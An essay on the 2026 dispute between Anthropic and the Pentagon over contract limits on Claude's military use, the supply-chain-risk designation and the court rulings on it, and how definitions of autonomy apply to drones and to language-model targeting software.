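The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over who may limit the use of a capable system. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree.

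Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

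Anthropic's public objection to "fully autonomous weapons" was that current models are too unreliable to justify taking people out of the loop entirely. This objection is about errors, not machines choosing their own ends. The contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", could be broader. "Warfare" might cover a program that assigns targets to a hundred drones as well as the drones, and "autonomous" might include weapons that a person supervises.

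A drone that attacks unless a supervisor stops it is autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but arguably not "fully autonomous" as Anthropic has publicly used the term. The two sides never had to resolve this difference, because the Pentagon objected to a supplier ruling out any lawful use, however the term was defined.

A change in the law would change what "any lawful use" permits. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and include a way to stop them. Liang describes its path through Congress as uncertain. If it passed, many of the weapons Anthropic had in mind might become unlawful, and the two positions would be closer than they looked in February.

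Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered the removal of the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the designation rested on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*). The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges did not dispute Lin's reading of the first statute, which requires a hostile motive, but held that the second does not require one.

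In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Until the full court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

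### Targeting software that can plan

In March 2026, the Pentagon was still using the language model Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. This doesn't show that Claude selected any target. Scale AI coined the term "agentic warfare" for systems that go beyond sorting information and "plan, test, and execute" actions in several steps.

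A commander might tell such a program to stop supplies from reaching a town before dawn. The program reads the night's reports and compares bombing a bridge, bombing a depot, and jamming the convoy's navigation. It estimates how many civilians each option would endanger and recommends bombing the bridge. If an officer then decides, the program has only given advice, but if its orders go straight to the drones, the program and the drones together select and attack the target.

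Britain's 2011 definition might lead to a different answer, because it required a system to understand the purpose of an order, with or without human oversight. Under it, anyone who accepts that the program understands the commander's purpose would have to call the program autonomous, even if an officer approves every strike. The V2U would probably meet the American definition but would not meet the British one.

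In this example, the commander set the program's goal and the program chose how to achieve it. Through training, its developers influenced how much weight it gives to civilians. They may also have trained it to refuse certain requests, though refusals can look like a sign that a machine has goals of its own. The government's evidence in the Anthropic case included an occasion when Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The judges attributed Claude's limits to Anthropic, which they said "encodes restrictions" to prevent tasks it wants to prevent (Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

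That fairly describes limits that a company chose. It fits less well with the preferences that researchers have found in language models and that no developer seems to have intended. But the lack of intent doesn't mean that the model chose them. People don't choose their accents, and usually nobody else does either. To have chosen its goals, the program would need to examine what it had come to pursue, compare that with other things it valued, and be able to give it up. A language model can argue against the commander's plan and may change its recommendation as a result. But if its developers have frozen the network, it starts the next mission with the same learned dispositions, plus any notes the software has kept.

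### Five tests

The table applies five tests to these systems. A weapon acts unaided if it can complete an attack after launch or activation without a person doing anything more. It selects within a class if people give it a description and it determines which matching object to attack.

| System | Acts unaided | Selects within a class | Trained on data | Learns in use | Has ends of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
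| Phalanx, automatic mode | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No sign of it | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No sign of it | No |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Disputed | Disputed | Unclear | No sign of it | No |
| Spiderweb drones | Only after losing the signal | Probably not | Probably | No sign of it | No |
| Altius, as reportedly used | No | No | Probably | No sign of it | No |
| V2U without a modem | Yes | Probably | Reportedly | No sign of it | No |
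| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | Reportedly | Unclear | Reportedly | No sign of it | No |
| Language-model targeting software | Only if nobody must approve | Yes, if its orders go straight to weapons | Yes | Usually not | Doubtful |

Both doubts about the Kargu-2's independence depend on whether an operator had marked its targets before the connection failed. As far as anyone has reported, the Spiderweb drones chose targets only from groups that operators had picked. The Altius would get a "yes" in the first two columns if its crew let it attack alone. The V2U's lack of a modem is good evidence that it acts unaided, but its ability to select targets is inferred from its network and from reports of its behaviour. The Molniya's entry under selection depends on whether its target was the petrol station or something the drone found there.

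The entries about training are partly guesses. The Phalanx and the Harpy can work from criteria that people write down, although later upgrades may have added trained software. The Spiderweb drones and the Altius recognise objects, and engineers now nearly always use trained networks for that. The software that the Kargu-2 was running in Libya is not publicly known.

None of the published accounts describes a weapon that changes its own neural network in the field. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told reporters that the Zaporizhzhia drone was a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. The Institute for the Study of War reports that people have to modify and retrain such models for new surroundings. A drone that blows itself up would gain little from learning in flight because it has no later mission. A V2U without a modem also cannot pass on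 what it learned to other V2Us.

People chose the kinds of target that all seven weapons look for, and no account describes a weapon changing them. The V2U drones that reportedly abandoned their planned mission in May 2025 came closest to departing from their instructions. But if no operator redirected them, they left their route to attack a kind of target their network already recognised, as the radar-hunting drone does when it detects a signal on its list.
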